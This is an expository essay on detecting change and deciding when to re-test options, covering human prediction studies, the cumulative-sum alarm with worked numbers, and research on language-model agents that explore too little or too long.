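*Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* proposes that people let old observations fade because keeping a precise belief takes effort, so their predictions follow recent outcomes. This happened in the paper's task even though the odds were fixed. If the explanation is right, the effect would persist in someone fully convinced that nothing was changing. Yu and Cohen note that people respond to runs even when the experimenter has told them the order is random, which fits this explanation, though people may also distrust experimenters.

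Evidence for randomness builds up slowly here too. In Yu and Cohen's model, pure randomness is the same as a world that changes on every trial. A learner that gradually adjusted its assumed rate of change took about 50,000 trials to conclude that the world was random, because a world that changes every 1.15 trials looks almost the same as one that changes every 1.16.

### An alarm for change

Instead of discounting old cards all the time, a player can keep the long record and watch for signs that it has become obsolete. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, does this with one running score. Suppose the player wants to know if the deck has moved from 70% blue to 50%. A red card is 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 times as likely on the new deck as on the old one, which is 0.74 bits of evidence for a change. A blue card is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 times as likely, or −0.49 bits.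 These values are close to a ratio of 3 to −2, so the player can use whole numbers:

1. Start the score at 0.
2. Add 3 for each red card and subtract 2 for each blue one.
3. If the score falls below 0, set it back to 0.
4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

The cards red, blue, blue, red, red give scores of 3, 1, 0, 3 and 6. On the old deck, the score tends to fall by half a point per card (0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5), but the third step resets it to zero whenever it goes negative, so it stays near zero. On the new deck, it tends to rise by half a point per card. Without the reset, a thousand cards from the old deck would drive the score to about −500, and it would take about a thousand cards from the new deck to bring it back to zero.

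| Threshold | Average wait for a false alarm if the deck stays 70% blue | Average delay after a change to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 160 cards | 22 cards |
| 20 | 450 cards | 32 cards |
| 30 | 2,800 cards | 51 cards |
| 40 | 16,000 cards | 71 cards |

Ten more points on the threshold add about 20 cards of delay and make false alarms almost six times rarer.

The best threshold depends on what the player does after an alarm. If the new deck is half red, changing colours gains nothing, but the deck might have a pattern, and the player loses nothing by betting on hunches to look for one. Suppose the player responds to each alarm with a 50-card search, which loses 6 correct predictions if the deck is still 70% blue. Suppose also that a real change always brings a rule that predicts every card, so each card of delay loses half a correct prediction on average. A threshold of 20 then loses about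 13 more predictions per thousand cards to false alarms than a threshold of 40, but saves about 20 per change by raising the alarm earlier. The lower threshold is therefore better only if changes come more often than about once every 1,500 cards.

This alarm doesn't detect a switch from the independent deck to the streaky one, because both are 70% blue. To catch streaks, the player needs a second score for pairs of successive colours. Once strong streaks began, this score would gain about 0.37 bits per card and reach a threshold equivalent to 30 points in around 20 cards. Each extra score adds its own false alarms, so a player can't watch for every change, just as they can't test every pattern.

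Programmers use similar tests to decide when a learning program should start exploring again. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) compares an agent that uses a variant called the Page-Hinkley test with one that follows the common practice of exploring less and less on a fixed schedule. When a new "jump" action made a better route possible, the first agent learned to use it and the second kept to its old route.

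### Options the agent has stopped trying

An alarm can respond only to outcomes the agent sees. Under partial feedback, an improvement in an option the agent has abandoned doesn't change the agent's own results, so it won't trigger an alarm based on them.

An earlier example showed that a player who reasons perfectly can settle permanently on the worse of two decks if the odds are fixed. If the odds can change, old evidence becomes less reliable. Suppose the first deck pays a nickel on 70% of draws, and the second paid on 50% when the player last tried it. On every draw, there is a chance h that the second deck improves to 90% and stays there. The probability that it has improved after t draws is 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ. If h is one in a thousand, this reaches 50% after 693 draws, even though the player has no new evidence about the second deck.

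The player can test the second deck with ten draws and switch if at least eight pay. This catches an improved deck 93% of the time and mistakes an unimproved one for it 5% of the time. Ignoring these errors, each test loses k = 10 × 0.2 = 2 nickels while the deck is still bad. If the player tests after every T draws, an improvement goes unnoticed for T/2 draws on average and loses g = 0.2 nickels on each. The average loss per draw before the improvement is therefore about

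k/T + h × g × T/2

which is smallest at T = √(2k / hg). With h at one in a thousand, T is about 141 draws and the loss is about 28 nickels per thousand draws. A player who never tests again pays nothing at first, but eventually loses 200 nickels per thousand draws for as long as the game lasts.

The best testing rate rises with the square root of the expected rate of change. If h is one in a hundred, the player should test after every 45 draws, and if it is one in ten thousand, after every 447. The rule fails when improvements are short-lived. If each one lasted only ten draws, it would usually end before the test did, and the player would do better to rely on the deck's long-run average.

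The player also has to estimate h, the rate at which options change. It can learn this rate only from options it keeps trying, so a player that never re-tests may underestimate how much it needs to re-test.

Seeing all the outcomes doesn't guarantee that people will notice an improvement. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022), 525 people chose 100 times between a button that always gave 250 points and a risky one that gave 500 or nothing. For some, the chance of 500 points rose steadily from 1% to 100%, and for others it fell from 100%. The best policy in both groups was to choose the risky button about half the time. People chose it 55% of the time when it was getting worse and only 35% when it was getting better. When it was improving, they kept choosing the safe button well after the risky one had become the better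 choice, even when the screen showed what both buttons had given. People who relied more on recent outcomes adapted better to both kinds of change.

### Language-model agents that search too little

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as running a command or searching a file, and to read the results. Such agents often face distribution shift, which means that the process generating outcomes changes after an agent has learned or its developers have trained it.

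Several studies find that these agents settle too early. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose 100 times between two options that each gave a reward about a quarter of the time. They almost always started with the same option and stayed with it after an early win. At their least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3% of losses, or about once in 44 choices. This did no harm because the options were equally good, but an agent that behaved this way would be slow to notice if the other option improved. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without notice. For most models, errors came mainly from sticking to the old rule, while people's errors were mostly of other kinds.

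JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models a limited number of queries to find the best solution to a puzzle that also had tempting but worse solutions. With 36 queries, GPT-5 without extended reasoning scored 90% as high as a few lines of search code on one puzzle and 62% as high on another. Models did better when the researchers split the same number of queries among several separate attempts. The researchers prove that splitting can't beat the best single strategy on these puzzles, so the gain shows that single attempts were getting stuck.

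More searching doesn't help if the agent runs the wrong tests. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), eight models chose among four responses to a series of cases, such as medical or security incidents, under a hidden rule. They could invent test cases and see how well each response would have done. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. One relevant factor was replaced by another, and the effect of a second relevant factor reversed. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol scored 62.

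For the six models that had learned something before the change, scores fell by an average of 26.9 points immediately afterwards, and none of the models fully recovered. In more than a third of the episodes analysed, the agent described the same rule before and after the change. When the researchers forced agents to test more, the number of distinct tests rose by more than half, but scores fell by two points on average. Within the same model, agents were better at identifying what had changed in episodes where they repeated more of their earlier tests. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, since repeating an old test is the most direct way to find out if its answer has changed.

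Agents can also notice that something has changed and fail to adapt. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took computer tasks that an agent had solved and changed something its solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. They kept only changes that defeated the original solution but left the task solvable. On the first of three sets of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 78% of attempts and Grok 4.20 in only 47%. Weaker models more often repeated what had just failed. The researchers built the changes around GPT-5.5's solutions and used GPT-5.5 to judge the attempts, which might favour or penalise it, but every model did worse on the changed tasks.

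An eight-billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary tasks solved 11% of tasks with a changed environment. When half of its training tasks included a change, it solved 28%, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. According to *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026), the original weakness likely arises because developers usually train agents to finish tasks in as few steps as possible, which gives them little reason to look around.

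### Language-model agents that search too long

Other agents keep gathering information after they have enough. Choi, Han and Lee (2026), in *JET*, gave agents questions about large collections of code, made them answer after every step, and graded each answer. The grades soon levelled off, but the agents often went on searching. In one case, the answer after three searches scored higher than the one after 26 more.

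Choi and colleagues found the same habit in records of a stronger model's work, which developers use to train smaller models by imitation. A model trained this way learns the unnecessary searches along with the useful ones. The researchers therefore cut each record at the earliest step with the highest grade, added a short explanation of why the information was now sufficient, and trained two small models on the result. When the records came from the small models themselves, searches fell by 11% to 33% and grades stayed almost the same. Grades vary by luck, so the highest-graded step isn't always where the agent knew enough. *CaRT* (2025) also trains models to choose at each step between seeking more information and giving a final answer, for example when diagnosing a patient.

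In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) found both failures in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They generated thousands of simulated business problems with known best solutions and trained the model on three kinds, rewarding only the final result. In one of their examples, a shopkeeper had to stock eight products whose profits varied over time. The untrained model wrote that it needed to check the products but checked only four before it started buying, and scored 0. The trained model checked all eight and got the top score of 1.

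The other problem was Weitzman's search, with a fee for opening each box. Both versions of the model found the same best box, worth 93.29, early on. The untrained model opened all 14 boxes for a total of 134 and ended with a loss of 40.71. The trained model stopped after eight, which cost 27, and kept 66.29. Its stated reason was that opening another box was worthwhile only if it revealed something far better, which is close to the reasoning behind a reservation price.

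These two pairs don't show how often such changes happen. Across all the fee-paying searches, which were not among the three kinds of problem used in training, the average score rose only from 0.310 to 0.376. On five kinds of planning problem, it rose from 0.204 to 0.815. The evidence that training taught the model when to stop paying is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it improved the model overall. Most of the gain on planning problems had little to do with gathering information. Given all the hidden numbers at the start, the untrained model still scored only 0.231 when it acted step by step. It scored 0.962 when it could answer the whole problem at once. The results also come from a single training run.

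Stopping too early and searching too long can have the same cause. An agent that doesn't weigh the likely gain from another test against the time and effort it takes will stop when its current answer looks good and continue when nothing prompts it to finish. A rule such as "explore more" corrects the early stopping but makes the overlong searches worse.

### A test in which there is always a rule

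ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games without instructions, measures how quickly an agent can find hidden structure. The player must discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. According to *Schema* (2026), the full set has 135 games, of which 25 are public. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score counts exploratory actions as well as those that carry out a plan. If a person's baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the level scores (h/a)², up to 115%, and later levels count for more. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore scores 25%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score doesn't count thinking, so it favours agents that rule out hypotheses by reasoning before they act.

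When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. An agent that finished every level and was equally efficient on each would score 79% if it took about one-eighth more actions than the human baseline.

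These scores show that within eight months, models went from almost total failure to finding unfamiliar rules nearly as efficiently as people. They don't show whether the models can tell when there is nothing to find. Every game has rules, so an agent would lose nothing by never giving up. Singh and colleagues also kept only tasks that a capable model could still solve. A test of whether models can recognise randomness would mix in games with random outcomes and reward the agent for identifying them quickly and then choosing the actions with the best odds.

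### When a test affects other people

The calculation for re-testing a deck assumed that only the player bears any losses from the test. An agent at work often runs tests that affect other people, who haven't agreed to them. Suppose a shop's agent sends parcels with courier A, which delivers 70% on time, because courier B managed only 50% a year ago. The agent could send ten parcels with B to find out whether it has improved. If it hasn't, on average two more customers will get their parcels late than if the agent had used A.

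If late parcels are worse for customers than the agent had assumed, a test does more harm, but so does staying with A after B has become better. In the formula T = √(2k / hg), k and g then rise in proportion and T stays the same, so the agent should test as often as before. It should test less often when a test causes damage that ordinary use doesn't. The agent can sometimes avoid this damage by choosing what to test with, for example by sending books with B and keeping medicines with A, but the test then shows less about how B handles medicines.

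Irreversible harm is a stronger objection. Suppose each test also has a 1% chance of a permanent loss worth 1,000 nickels. This adds 10 nickels to the expected cost of a test and lengthens the interval given by the formula from 141 draws to 346. But an agent that runs 100 tests on this schedule has a 63% chance of causing the loss at least once. The formula also depends on the 1% figure, which is hardest to estimate for an action the agent has never tried. A person who can't undo the damage may reasonably prefer to forbid the test, even if that means missing some improvements.

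The agent can often learn about a change without running the test, by watching what happens when others use the option. For example, courier B might publish its delivery times. This brings partial feedback closer to full feedback. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, scores rose by an average of 9.4 points when agents could keep evidence from past cases in view instead of relying on their own tests. But one model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse. It cut back its own testing the most and may have relied on evidence from before the rule changed. Watching others can also mislead, since the customers who choose B may live in places that are easy to reach.

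Asking somebody who knows can work better still. When Singh and colleagues told agents exactly what had changed, without saying what to do about it, the agents recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance. That is an upper estimate for asking, because an agent has to suspect a change before it asks, and the person may not know the answer. Questions also take up people's time, so an agent that asks before every step would soon use more of their time than it saves.

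A simulation lets the agent run as many tests as it likes without harming anyone, but it includes only the changes its builders know about. If they built it from last year's deliveries, courier B would still be late half the time in the simulation, however many tests the agent ran.
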